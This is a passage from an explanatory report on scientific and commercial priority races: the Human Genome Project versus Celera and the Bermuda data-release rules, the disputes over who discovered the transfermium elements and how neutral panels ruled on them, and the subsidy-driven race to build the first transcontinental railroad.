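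The promise not to criticise lasted about seven months. The teams exchanged papers shortly before publication, and Lander criticised Celera's paper to American reporters almost as soon as he had read it. In London, Sulston and a colleague told science correspondents that Celera's method had not worked as claimed and that the company had used more of the HGP's data than it admitted. Collins, who kept quiet, had made the promise privately on behalf of laboratories in six countries, and many of their scientists had never seen the terms. Sulston did not face the political constraints on a US government official, and he had gone along with the cheerful tone in June because the Wellcome Trust wanted it.

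### The argument over Celera's method

In March 2002 Waterston, Lander and Sulston published their criticism in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to Maher's *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, this was the first time the dispute had appeared in the scientific literature.

The critics' case that Celera's sequence was not independent rested mainly on how the company had used the public data. Celera had taken the HGP's assembled sequence, cut it by computer into imitation reads of 550 letters, and mixed these with its own reads. The company said this would break up any mistakes in the HGP's assembly, which the critics accepted as a reasonable aim. But real reads fall at random and leave gaps, whereas the imitation reads were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half its length. A page copied onto strips that overlap in this way can be put back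 together even after the strips are shuffled, by matching the text they share.

Waterston and colleagues also tried evenly spaced reads in their chromosome 22 simulation. With only twofold coverage, half of the sequence was in unbroken runs of at least 421,000 letters. That was almost 40 times the length they got from random reads at fivefold coverage, which was about the coverage Celera had collected. So the imitation reads preserved most of the HGP's assembly, and nobody could tell from Celera's paper how much its own data had contributed.

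Celera's whole-genome assembly, which included the HGP's data, consisted of about 221,000 contigs linked into 118,968 scaffolds. This was much closer to Maynard Olson's forecast of more than 100,000 pieces than to Venter's, though Venter had assumed tenfold coverage and Celera stopped at about half that.

Celera's scientists replied in the journal's next issue that the public data had played little part in their assembly. Sulston concedes that Celera's program would have lost some of the hidden information at the first stage, but says nobody disputed the use of HGP data in the later stages, when Celera filled gaps and placed the pieces on chromosomes. The critics' complaint was that Celera's paper did not show that the method had worked on a human genome, though they did not say that it never could.

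Celera's later assembly, made from its own reads and short sequences at the ends of large clones, came closer to providing the missing test. In *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004), the company's scientists judged its accuracy by comparing it with the nearly complete sequence that the HGP had since produced. The two teams could not have made this comparison in 2000, because neither had finished the genome.

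### Finishing again in 2003, 2004 and 2022

At the ceremony, Clinton promised a "virtually error-free final draft" before the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. The HGP announced its finished sequence in April 2003, just in time for the anniversary. The sequence its scientists described in full in October 2004 still had 341 gaps and lacked the highly repetitive regions that the HGP had left out from the start. In 2022 another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, filled in nearly 200 million letters missing from earlier versions, using machines that read much longer stretches of DNA.

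None of these later announcements needed a truce, because no rival was claiming the same achievement at the time. The HGP had also published its accuracy standard years before the 2003 announcement, so outsiders could check the result against it. In June 2000 the HGP had a published standard too, but it had to announce on a day that suited two politicians, whether or not it had met that standard.

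### Whether anyone slowed down

The truce came too late to affect most of the sequencing. Nature's *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020) points out that both teams kept working throughout the negotiations. By June, Wade reported, it was too late to pool their efforts. Celera stopped reading human DNA that month, but it had said in January that it would stop at about fourfold coverage. The public laboratories went on adding to the databases every day. If anything, the agreed date made the final weeks more hurried, because it brought the HGP's main celebration forward by about three months.

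The agreement may have eased the pressure to finish the papers quickly. Once the teams had agreed to publish simultaneously, neither could lose priority by taking longer, and the target slipped from September to the following February. Sulston was vaguely aware that Collins was negotiating with Venter for a later date to give the HGP more time, and the HGP expanded its paper to include a much fuller analysis of the genome. Its referee, Green, sent fourteen closely typed pages of comments, which the HGP's scientists spent Christmas addressing. The dispute with Science and the authors' growing ambitions also caused delay, but the papers are the one part of the work where the agreement plausibly gave people time to be more careful.

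Some scientists feared that the celebrations would slow the work. Olson wrote in Nature that each new press conference sapped the morale of people who came in every day to do what the newspapers said was already done. Sulston replied that the Sanger Centre's staff and funders were fully committed to finishing, and by the time he wrote his memoir the HGP had finished nine-tenths of the sequence. He also doubts that the race did much to change when the sequence was finished. His centre had funding from 1996 to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002, and he thinks competition among the public laboratories would have kept the others at the same pace.

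The rivalry continued over the mouse genome, which helps scientists interpret the human one. In June 2000 Celera told the press that it would sequence the mouse by the end of the year. In October the Wellcome Trust, six of the National Institutes of Health and three companies formed a consortium to do the same and release the data freely. The consortium had a draft with threefold coverage by May 2001. In July Celera announced one with fivefold coverage, which some laboratories paid to see, and Venter called unsuccessfully for an end to public funding of mouse sequencing, as he had once done for the human genome.

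## Agreements to release data during the race

The truce of June 2000 did not change either side's rules about its data. The HGP had adopted its rules at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, more than two years before Celera's launch. About 50 scientists and officials met there to plan the sequencing of the remaining 99 percent of the genome, and they agreed that laboratories would put their sequence online as they produced it, instead of waiting to publish a paper. This agreement applied during the sequencing, unlike the joint announcement, which came when most of the work was over.

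### What the laboratories agreed in Bermuda

Sulston wrote the terms, which became known as the Bermuda Principles, on a whiteboard at the end of the meeting. Under these terms, large sequencing centres would automatically post every assembly longer than 1,000 letters on their own websites, "preferably daily", and would send finished sequence to the public databases immediately (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*). In 1997 the group raised the threshold to 2,000 letters. The earlier American policy, from 1992, had given laboratories six months to release their data.

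The idea came from biologists who studied a nematode worm. Sulston in Cambridge and Waterston in St. Louis had worked together on its genome since the 1980s, and they shared their maps long before publication to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. By 1995 better software had made their unfinished sequence reliable enough to be useful, and they were posting human as well as worm data. Scientists hunting for human disease genes were far more secretive, because the first team to find a gene took most of the credit and perhaps a patent.

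Concern about patents was one reason for bringing the worm biologists' habits to the human genome. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments. Venter's team, then at the NIH, had sequenced them without knowing what most of the genes did. The NIH later dropped its applications, but several companies filed similar ones. An invention has to be new to qualify for a patent, so a sequence already on a public website was hard to patent. The scientists in Bermuda did not object to patents on genes whose function someone had worked out, and many hoped that free data would lead to more such patents.

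They also worried about how the project looked to other scientists. Michael Morgan, who organised the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, writes in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011) that the principles helped dispel the impression that a small, massively funded group would get an unfair advantage over everyone else.

### Who objected

Maynard Olson refused to attend the meeting. He did not want to patent anything, but he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was working properly or a technician knew what he was doing. One scientist at the meeting said that many people there were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Venter and his colleague Mark Adams argued in Science that centres could release data every night if they wished, but that nobody should require every laboratory to do so, because scientists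 should be cautious about unreviewed data.

Sulston answered that the nightly data were a pre-release, which people could use or ignore, and that posting them did not affect the quality of the finished sequence. Scientists did use them. Thomas Caskey, a geneticist who was at the meeting, later recalled that almost every cell biologist he knew started the morning by looking at the latest entries.

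According to official accounts, everyone at the meeting endorsed the principles. Olson doubts that even a majority did, though he was not in the room. The delegates voted by show of hands and only "on a personal basis", since most could not commit their governments.

### How funders enforced the rules

The Wellcome Trust and the NIH paid for about 90 percent of the HGP's human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants. The NIH could not forbid patents, because the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and other grant recipients patent what they invent with public money. Instead, it warned that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and said it would watch for attempts to patent it. Laboratories that broke the release rule could expect this to count against them when they next applied for money, according to the economist Heidi Williams (2010) in *Intellectual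 Property Rights and Innovation*.

The rule caused more difficulty outside the United States. An American inventor had a year after publishing a sequence to apply for a patent, but many other countries allowed no such delay, so scientists there lost even well-founded patent claims when they posted their data. Germany's research ministry had also promised eight drug and chemical companies early access to data. Scientists in its programme could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had access for three months before the data became public.

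In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if it continued, Germany would not really be taking part in the HGP. Rosenthal threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By the next Bermuda meeting the ministry had exempted its human-sequencing groups, and the other delegates applauded. The ministry later said it could not trace a single patent to the companies' head start. In 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Morgan sent a similar letter about delays in Japan to Ken-ichi Matsubara of Osaka University, a leader of the country's genome research. Japan's science agency let the main sequencing programme follow the rules under an unwritten understanding. China had to accept the rules to join the HGP in 1999.

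Morgan describes the HGP as a "club" whose members had to agree to the principles. This requirement worked on governments and scientists who badly wanted to belong, but it gave the HGP no leverage over Venter, who left to start a company with private money.

Even members did not always comply. A month before the 1996 meeting, the Sanger Centre itself was posting data weekly, and a year later some centres were still posting only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that the important thing was to release the data well before publication.

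### One side's data open, the other's closed

Daily release let everyone check how much each centre had sequenced. Waterston recalled that if a sequence "wasn't out there, it didn't count". From 1997, a centre could reserve at most about three times as much of the genome as it had released in the previous year, so it could not keep a chromosome reserved just by promising to sequence it. This discouraged one kind of racing, in which laboratories claim parts of the genome early to keep others out. But the openness also created pressure, and Sulston found it "terrifyingly public" in 1999 because anyone could look up what his centre had or had not done.

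The rules also reduced what a company such as Celera could gain by winning. Once the HGP had released the bare sequence, no company could patent it or charge much for a copy. But this protected only the parts that the HGP published first, which gave the public laboratories a new reason to hurry. Sulston used this as one of his arguments for the rushed draft of 2000.

Celera could download everything the HGP produced and add it to its own reads, but the HGP could not see Celera's data and had to judge the company's progress from its press releases. Open data may calm a race if each side can see that the other is not far ahead. The HGP's leaders could not check this, so they had to plan for the worst.

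The rules did help the HGP keep its funding, which also kept the race going. In June 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked whether Celera had made the public project redundant. Collins compared the HGP's 24-hour rule with Celera's plan to release data every three months, which nobody could enforce, and the committee's members concluded that both projects should continue. Waterston doubts that the Bermuda agreement would have had as much impact without Celera as a contrast.

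### Celera's terms

Outside Celera, only paying subscribers could see the company's human sequence until February 2001, when Science published its paper. According to Sulston, academic scientists could download one million letters a week from Celera's website if they agreed not to pass them on. At that rate, downloading all 2.91 billion letters would have taken about 56 years. Scientists who wanted more needed a senior member of their institution to sign a guarantee that nobody would redistribute the data. Companies had to pay and accept the same ban.

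Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, argued that a company was entitled to protect its investment and that Celera's website met the journal's requirement for a public database. The HGP's leaders took their own paper to Nature over Celera's terms. Their main scientific objection was that anyone looking for genes needs to search all the data at once, and the ban on redistribution kept Celera's sequence out of the free databases. A public sequencing laboratory risked a lawsuit just by looking at the sequence. Michael Ashburner, a fruit fly geneticist at Cambridge, said he would no longer review papers for Science or submit any to it, and urged its board of reviewing editors to resign.

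Kennedy's compromise let outsiders examine a sequence that Celera might otherwise have kept for its customers. But it changed the usual bargain that Merton described, because Celera got the credit and kept control of the data.

Even temporary control of the data was worth a lot of money. Williams cites reports that drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year, while universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. These customers knew that the HGP would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up anyway because "they didn't want to wait for it". The Bermuda rules had reduced Celera's prize from lasting ownership to a lead of about two years, but that was still enough reason to race. Celera eventually put its sequence in GenBank, the American public database.

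### Drug companies that paid for open data

In 1994 managers at the drug company Merck feared that firms such as Human Genome Sciences and Incyte would win broad patents on gene fragments and obstruct everyone else's research. Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and release the sequences within 48 hours, with no special access for Merck. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

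In 1999 ten competing drug companies and the Wellcome Trust similarly formed the SNP Consortium to find single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Researchers use SNPs as markers to find genes involved in disease and to study why people respond differently to drugs. The consortium paid for the search and made the results public, without restrictions on their use. Other companies joined later, and Morgan, who helped to set it up, counts twelve industrial partners.

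Each company wanted to own important SNPs but would lose out if a competitor or a small genomics firm got them first. A company that chose not to search for them would have had to trust everyone else to do the same. Paying for a public map removed the reward for finding the markers first, and the members could go on competing over drugs, which were worth far more to them. This is a purer case of reducing the prize than the Bermuda agreement, because the competitors themselves gave it up.

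Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up markets, so they have to be careful when they work together. The SNP Consortium's openness helped, because outsiders could get the same research data as its members. The members also made no agreements about the price or development of their drugs. This approach would be harder to use for a finished product, since companies can give away a shared tool much more easily than a product they sell.

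### Protecting the people who produce the data

Teams that release data before publication risk having another team analyse the data and publish first. Scientists still earned most of their credit from papers, and even in the early 1990s some laboratory heads had worried that early release would harm the careers of their junior colleagues. From 1998 the HGP revised its guidance several times on how others could use the data while being fair to those who had generated them.

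In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust held a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, for data producers, data users, funders and journal editors. They extended rapid release to other "community resource projects", meaning large projects that exist mainly to create data for other scientists. Users could work with the data freely, but in return they should cite the producers and leave them the chance to publish the first overall analysis of their own data set.

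Participants at a 2009 meeting in Toronto applied the same approach to large projects in other areas of biology. They recommended that producers publish an early statement describing their data and planned analyses, so that others would know which analyses to leave to them. They also recommended that any protected period for producers to publish first should ideally end within a year.

These agreements restored some of the reward for being first that the Bermuda rules had taken away. A team that expects others to respect its claim can take longer over its analysis, as can a biologist who knows that a journal will still consider a scooped paper. But the protection is fairly weak. Anyone can download the data, and a user who ignores the request breaks no law, so the protection depends on good manners and on what editors and funders will tolerate. It also makes other scientists wait, so a fixed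 time limit is better than an open-ended claim.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera stopped sequencing human DNA in 2000, and the HGP continued until it had covered every gene in Celera's published draft. In a 2013 study in the Journal of Political Economy, Williams used this difference in timing to measure how Celera's terms affected later research. She identified 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of those known, that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. Each stayed under the company's terms until the HGP sequenced it in 2002 or 2003.

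She first compared these genes with others that had been sequenced in the same year but were free from the start:

| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Papers per gene linking it to a trait or disease, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link by 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
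| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because public laboratories had targeted some medically important genes early and may have left Celera with less interesting ones. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33, so much of the original gap came from differences between the genes.

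To deal with this, she followed the same genes over time. Scientists published more about a gene once the HGP had released it. While Celera's terms applied, a gene attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year, a drop equal to about 45 percent of the average for all genes, and the chance that anyone had linked it to a trait was 8 percentage points lower.

Williams then looked only at Celera genes, comparing the 1,047 that the HGP released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so which genes spent an extra year under Celera's terms was close to random. Scientists soon published as many new papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one, but several years afterwards the later group still had fewer known links to traits, which suggests that the lost year of research was never made up. Across all the tests, Williams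 estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

This is a large effect for terms that let academics use the data for free. Uncertainty about the terms may explain part of it. One scientist told Williams she was not sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. A company that wanted to sell a test based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence, which meant revealing its idea to a firm that could develop the test itself.

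Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the race got the whole genome sequenced sooner, that gain could outweigh the loss on these genes. Some researchers may also have switched to genes that were free to use, in which case the figures overstate the fall in total research.

Patents seem to have done less damage. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would again have been misleading. After correcting for this in two ways, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later work.

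Access is the most likely explanation for the different results. A patent applicant has to describe the invention in a document that eventually becomes public, and patent holders often don't enforce their patents against academic researchers. Celera made people sign an agreement before they could see the sequence. If access is the reason, an agreement to release data could protect later research while still letting companies patent their inventions.

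## Criteria set by a neutral body: who discovered the heavy elements

For about thirty years, the scientists who make new chemical elements, like the two genome teams, had no referee they all accepted. Their international unions then appointed a panel of outsiders to decide who had discovered which elements. The panel published its criteria in 1991, before any verdicts, and later panels used the same criteria for every element up to 118.

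Each element has its own atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus. Uranium has 92, and scientists have to make the heavier elements artificially. The disputes were over the transfermium elements, which come after fermium, number 100. Three laboratories competed to make them: the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, and, from about 1980, the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt, West Germany.

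### Why several laboratories could claim the same element

To make element 104, the Berkeley scientists fired carbon nuclei (6 protons) at californium (98), while the Dubna scientists fired neon (10) at plutonium (94). If two nuclei fuse and keep all their protons, the result has 104. But most fused nuclei split at once, some shed protons, and traces of lead in the target can produce lighter atoms that decay in a similar way. Very few atoms of the new element survive. *The Search for Superheavy Elements* (Kragh, 2017) puts Berkeley's first yield of element 101 at 17 atoms. The Darmstadt team claimed element 109 in 1982 from one atom, with a half-life of about five thousandths of a second.

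The scientists had to identify the elements they made by how they decayed. A nucleus that emits an alpha particle loses two protons, so element 104 turns into element 102. The Berkeley team looked for a known isotope (a version of an element with a particular number of neutrons) among the decay products and worked backward to the parent. Many of Dubna's claims relied on spontaneous fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits by itself. The fragments leave tracks in a detector but do not show how many protons the original nucleus had. The Dubna scientists inferred the number of protons from how the yield changed with the beam and the target. The Americans did not accept fission alone as proof, according to Distillations' *The Transfermium Wars* (2019).

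By custom, the discoverers of an element chose its name, which gave them a reason to announce early. In 1957 an international team in Stockholm claimed element 102 and called it nobelium, and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) quickly accepted the name. Groups at Berkeley and Dubna could not reproduce the result, and each then claimed the element for itself. By that time the name nobelium was in textbooks, and it is still used today.

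### A committee that never met

Around 1969, IUPAC's nomenclature commission suggested that nobody name a new element until five years after the first claim, so that another laboratory could confirm it. American and Soviet scientists mostly ignored the suggestion. In 1974 IUPAC and its counterpart in physics, IUPAP, appointed three American experts, three Soviet experts and three from other countries to consider the rival claims to elements 104 and 105. The two bodies also wanted the experts to persuade the rival laboratories to repeat their experiments in front of each other's representatives.

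The committee never met or issued a report, although some of its members exchanged letters. *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111* (Greenwood, 1997) attributes this partly to the committee's composition. Kragh thinks poor communication with the laboratories also contributed. In 1977 IUPAP said it had lost interest because the existence of the two elements was doubtful.

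Direct talks went no better. At a meeting in September 1975, Glenn Seaborg, a leading figure at Berkeley, accused the Soviet scientists of not taking the Americans seriously. The following May, Seaborg's colleague Albert Ghiorso had an angry confrontation with Georgy Flerov of Dubna. Later that year Ghiorso called checking Dubna's results "a thankless chase" and announced that Berkeley, then the only other laboratory able to do it, would stop confirming or denying them.

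### Criteria before verdicts

IUPAP proposed a fresh start in 1985. The two unions set up the Transfermium Working Group, chaired by the British nuclear physicist Denys Wilkinson, and deliberately chose nobody from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany. The nine members came from Britain, France, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Czechoslovakia. They met seven times between 1988 and 1991, usually for about a week, including once at each of the three laboratories.

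The unions divided the work into two phases. The group would first write criteria in consultation with the laboratories, then apply them. IUPAC's *Criteria that must be satisfied for the Discovery of a New Chemical Element* (1991) explains that the members found they could not judge a criterion without trying it on real examples. So they tested their drafts on old cases in which nobody disputed who came first, including some in which the identification later proved wrong. The laboratories read the draft and agreed to its main points. In the second phase, the group asked them factual questions but did not discuss its verdicts with them.

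Setting the criteria before judging the claims made it harder for a laboratory to shape the rules around its own claims, although each knew its data well enough to guess which rules would help. It also made it awkward for a laboratory to reject the criteria after seeing the results.

Under the criteria, scientists have discovered an element when they show beyond reasonable doubt that a nucleus with a new atomic number exists and lasts at least 10^-14 seconds. A nucleus needs about that long to collect its electrons and become an atom with chemical properties. The discoverers do not have to establish the exact atomic number, only that nobody has observed it before.

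The unions had asked for criteria that "must be satisfied", but the group declined to write a complete set. Its members thought that very few properties could prove a discovery alone, and the only example they considered uncontroversial was an element's characteristic X-ray spectrum. Everything else depended on combinations of evidence that would vary from case to case, and they feared that a fixed list would put research in a "strait jacket". They also did not always insist that someone repeat an experiment, because making even one atom could take so much work. This flexibility left a lot to their own judgement, and they acknowledged in the later verdicts that "there can be no complete objectivity in these matters".

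The group decided to write a "discovery profile" for each element, a history of the important papers with an assessment of what each had contributed. Suppose one team publishes suggestive evidence, a second team publishes a full proof, and later work shows that the first team had seen the element after all. Giving all the credit to either team would be unfair to the other. The members also thought it absurd to name one winner when two independent teams had finished almost together. "An absolute priority would often equate to an absolute injustice," they wrote. The group openly rejected the winner-takes-all custom that Wallace had described in 1858.

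### The verdicts

The group finished its work in 1991. Wilkinson, Wapstra and colleagues (1993), in *Discovery of the transfermium elements*, reached these conclusions:

| Element | Credit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Berkeley | Strong evidence in 1955, certainty in 1958 |
| 102 | Dubna | Two papers published in 1966 |
| 103 | Berkeley and Dubna | Papers from both laboratories, 1961–1971 |
| 104 | Berkeley and Dubna | Alpha decay at Berkeley and chemistry at Dubna, 1969–1970 |
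| 105 | Berkeley and Dubna | Separate work at both laboratories, 1970 |
| 106 | Berkeley, with the Livermore laboratory | Work in 1974 |
| 107 | Darmstadt | Work in 1981 |
| 108 | Mainly Darmstadt | Work in 1984, with simultaneous but less detailed work at Dubna |
| 109 | Darmstadt | One atom in 1982 |

They found no adequate evidence yet for elements 110 to 112. On element 102, they thought it highly unlikely that the Stockholm team had seen it. They concluded that Berkeley had probably misidentified what it saw in 1958.

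When two laboratories disagreed, the group sometimes gave one of them all the credit. Dubna reported element 106 at about the same time as Berkeley but got no share because its evidence was too weak. The group said Dubna deserved substantial credit for inventing the method Darmstadt used to make elements 107 to 109, but its task was to decide element by element, so the table didn't include methods.

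Element 104 was the most difficult case. Dubna's original claim, made in 1964, depended on an isotope with a half-life of 0.3 seconds that turned out not to exist. The working group relied instead on a later Dubna experiment. Scientists there turned newly made atoms into chlorides within a fraction of a second and carried them in a stream of gas through a heated tube. The chlorides of the elements just before 104 mostly stay behind in the tube, but the chloride of 104 should be volatile enough to get through. The detectors at the end recorded 14 fissions in the first runs and more than 60 in a repeat. When the team replaced part of the tube with potassium chloride, which traps such compounds, the fissions stopped.

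The Dubna scientists had believed these results confirmed the 0.3-second half-life. The working group redid the statistics and decided that the atoms belonged to a different isotope of element 104, with a half-life of about three seconds. The case closely resembled the working group's own puzzle about priority. A Dubna paper submitted in October 1968 had made the discovery probable, a Berkeley paper of May 1969 was convincing, and the editors received Dubna's own proof that August. For element 105, Berkeley's convincing paper came in April 1970 and Dubna's in June. If all the credit had gone to the first convincing paper, Berkeley would have been the sole discoverer of both elements.

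### What the laboratories replied

IUPAC invited all three laboratories to comment, and their replies appear in *Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'* (Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues, 1993). Ghiorso and Seaborg wrote for Berkeley that the findings were "riddled with errors of omission and commission". They accepted the verdicts on elements 103 and 106 but not the shared credit for 104 and 105. They thought it unfair to credit Dubna in 1991 with a discovery that its scientists had not understood twenty years earlier. They also complained that Dubna had arranged for the group to visit it last, which gave Dubna the final word and the group's help in reinterpreting old data.

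Oganessian and Zvara, replying for Dubna, thought the group had undervalued some of their papers on elements 103 to 105. But they wrote that by agreeing to cooperate, they had "assumed an obligation to respect its decision". The Darmstadt scientists still believed that they alone had discovered element 108 but otherwise accepted the conclusions. The group's former members answered that they had asked each laboratory to point out any missing publications, and that Berkeley's criticisms gave them no reason to change anything except six misprints.

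Berkeley's objection about hindsight had merit, since the group credited an experiment whose authors had misread part of their own result. Berkeley also complained that the group had too few nuclear chemists. IUPAP had chosen seven of the nine members, and according to Kragh only one member, Marc Lefort, had worked on superheavy elements. By excluding the three countries with the leading laboratories, the unions had ruled out most of the people who knew the subject best. Outside panels verifying AI milestones could face the same problem.

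### The quarrel over names

The group could divide the credit for element 104 between two laboratories, but the element could have only one name. The unions had given the group no say over names, which IUPAC's nomenclature commission recommended. The commission held that a name implied nothing about who had made the discovery, but many of the scientists saw it as part of the reward for the discovery.

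The group had hoped that the laboratories would propose names together. Darmstadt and Dubna managed to do so. Darmstadt even adopted nielsbohrium, which Flerov had once proposed for element 105, as its name for element 107, in recognition of Dubna's method. Berkeley and Dubna could not agree on theirs. In 1994 the commission produced its own list:

| Element | Names the laboratories wanted | IUPAC, 1994 | Final name, 1997 |
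|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Kurchatovium (Dubna), rutherfordium (Berkeley) | Dubnium | Rutherfordium |
| 105 | Nielsbohrium (Dubna), hahnium (Berkeley) | Joliotium | Dubnium |
| 106 | Seaborgium (Berkeley) | Rutherfordium | Seaborgium |
| 107 | Nielsbohrium (Darmstadt) | Bohrium | Bohrium |
| 108 | Hassium (Darmstadt) | Hahnium | Hassium |
| 109 | Meitnerium (Darmstadt) | Meitnerium | Meitnerium |

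The commission had rejected the name seaborgium for the one disputed element credited to Berkeley alone, on the grounds that Seaborg was still alive. The American Chemical Society had already endorsed a different list of names, and American scientists questioned whether IUPAC had the right to overrule discoverers. Seaborg's friends organised a letter-writing campaign. IUPAC proposed another list in 1995, and its council approved the final one in 1997. In the meantime Greenwood, who had served on the working group, advised chemists to use atomic numbers instead of the disputed names.

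The compromise roughly matched the verdicts. Berkeley got its choice of name for element 106. Of the two elements with shared credit, 104 got the name Berkeley had proposed and 105 was named after Dubna. The compromise still took four years to reach after the laboratories' replies appeared, probably because the unions had one body assign credit and another choose the names, and the second didn't have to follow the first.

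### Claims to later elements

In the summer of 1999 a Berkeley team of 15 announced that it had made elements 116 and 118. Neither Berkeley nor other laboratories could reproduce the result, and investigators concluded that someone had fabricated some of the data. Berkeley fired Viktor Ninov, who had led the analysis and who denied fabricating data. The other 14 team members retracted the claim in July 2002. Ninov had earlier analysed data at Darmstadt, where scientists rechecked their records and found two spurious decay chains. Darmstadt's claims to elements 111 and 112 did not depend on the false data.

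The agreed criteria had been in force for eight years when the false claim was made, but they did not prevent it. Hofmann (2019), in *Criteria for New Element Discovery*, suggests that people manipulate data out of "an obsession for recognition" and a wish to satisfy their sponsors. Other scientists exposed the problem when they tried to repeat the experiment. The unions had not recognised the claim, so they had no discovery or name to withdraw. In 1957, by contrast, IUPAC had accepted a name for an element that its claimants had probably not made.

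Since 1999 the unions have appointed joint working parties to judge new claims. Members cannot come from the claimants' laboratories, but they can now come from the same countries. Paul Karol, an American nuclear chemist who had called the original group's study "flawed", served on all of the working parties. The working parties credited Darmstadt with elements 110 to 112, the Japanese institute RIKEN with 113, and collaborations working at Dubna with 114 to 118. The laboratories accepted these decisions, although other scientists continued to discuss details of the ruling on 113, 115 and 117.

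The working parties were slow and hard to satisfy. *On the Claims for Discovery of Elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116, and 118* (2003) described the data on element 112 as high-quality, with plausible interpretations, but the Darmstadt team, which had announced its result in 1996, was not recognized until 2009. The team that made element 118 published its main evidence in 2006 and waited ten years for recognition. The working parties also repeatedly turned down the Israeli physicist Amnon Marinov, who had claimed element 112 since 1971 and whose results nobody else could reproduce. The delays were tolerable because little outside the field depended on the answer.

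The delays probably changed the incentives somewhat. A team can no longer get an official name by announcing early, since IUPAC will not consider one until a working party has accepted the discovery. But a team still benefits from being first with a good claim, except when two teams finish so close together that they might share the credit. The verdicts on elements 101 to 109 came years after the work, so they cannot have slowed it.

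In 2017 the unions appointed six scientists to revise the criteria before anyone claimed element 119. This time they included people from Berkeley, Dubna, Darmstadt and RIKEN, because the group would write rules, not judge claims. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues explain in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (2020) that experimental methods had changed since 1991. The newest elements decayed through chains of isotopes that did not lead to any known nucleus, so scientists could not identify them by working backward from one, as Berkeley had done. The unions received a draft in May 2018, took comments for five months and accepted the final version in 2020. Like their predecessors, the six refused to write a checklist. Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp* reported that they instead suggested how much weight to give different kinds of physical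 and chemical evidence.

No laboratory has yet used the revised criteria. The periodic table has gained no new elements in ten years, according to Oslobođenje's *Hoće li se periodni sistem elemenata ikada dovršiti* (2026). Laboratories are still racing to make element 119, and Hunt's *Beyond oganesson* (2026) describes political tension and scientific rivalry among them.

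## Dividing the prize: a railroad junction and the HIV patents

The panels that judged claims to new elements could award only credit, but rivals fighting over money, land or patents can divide them among themselves. The two companies that built the first American transcontinental railroad did so in April 1869, while their crews were still at work. The American and French governments did so in 1987, when they agreed to share the patents on an AIDS blood test that their scientists had already developed.

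### A subsidy for every mile

The Union Pacific built west from Omaha, Nebraska, and the Central Pacific built east from Sacramento, California. Under *An Act To aid in the construction of a railroad*, which President Lincoln signed in July 1862, the government lent each company bonds for every mile it finished, which the company had to pay off after thirty years. Each company received $16,000 in bonds per mile on the plains, $48,000 in the mountains, and $32,000 in the country between the Rockies and the Sierra Nevada, where the two lines eventually met. The government also gave the company ten square miles of public land for each mile.

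The route had a fixed length, so each mile one company built was a mile the other could not be paid for. The companies also wanted the business along the route. According to PBS's *The Race to Utah*, the first line to get near Salt Lake City could count on the Mormon settlers' traffic, and the line that went through Weber Canyon would have the canyon's coal.

Congress had originally put the meeting point at the California border. Grenville Dodge, the Union Pacific's chief engineer, recalls in *How We Built the Union Pacific Railway* that in 1864 Congress let the Central Pacific build 150 miles further east, and that it dropped the limit two years later. The 1866 law required each company to build until it met the other, and allowed it to work on difficult ground up to 300 miles ahead of its finished track. Senator John Sherman later explained that the meeting point had been "left undetermined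 in order to induce each road to hasten" its work, according to the National Park Service's *Golden Spike Cultural Landscape Report*.

The incentive worked, and the companies' rails met in May 1869, more than seven years before the 1862 law's deadline of July 1876. The Union Pacific had told Dodge to build as much as he could in 1868 no matter what it cost, and his crews laid track through the snow and ice of the Wasatch Mountains that winter. He estimated that forcing the pace added more than $10 million to the cost, about as much as the government would lend on 310 miles of line at the $32,000 rate.

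### Grading past each other

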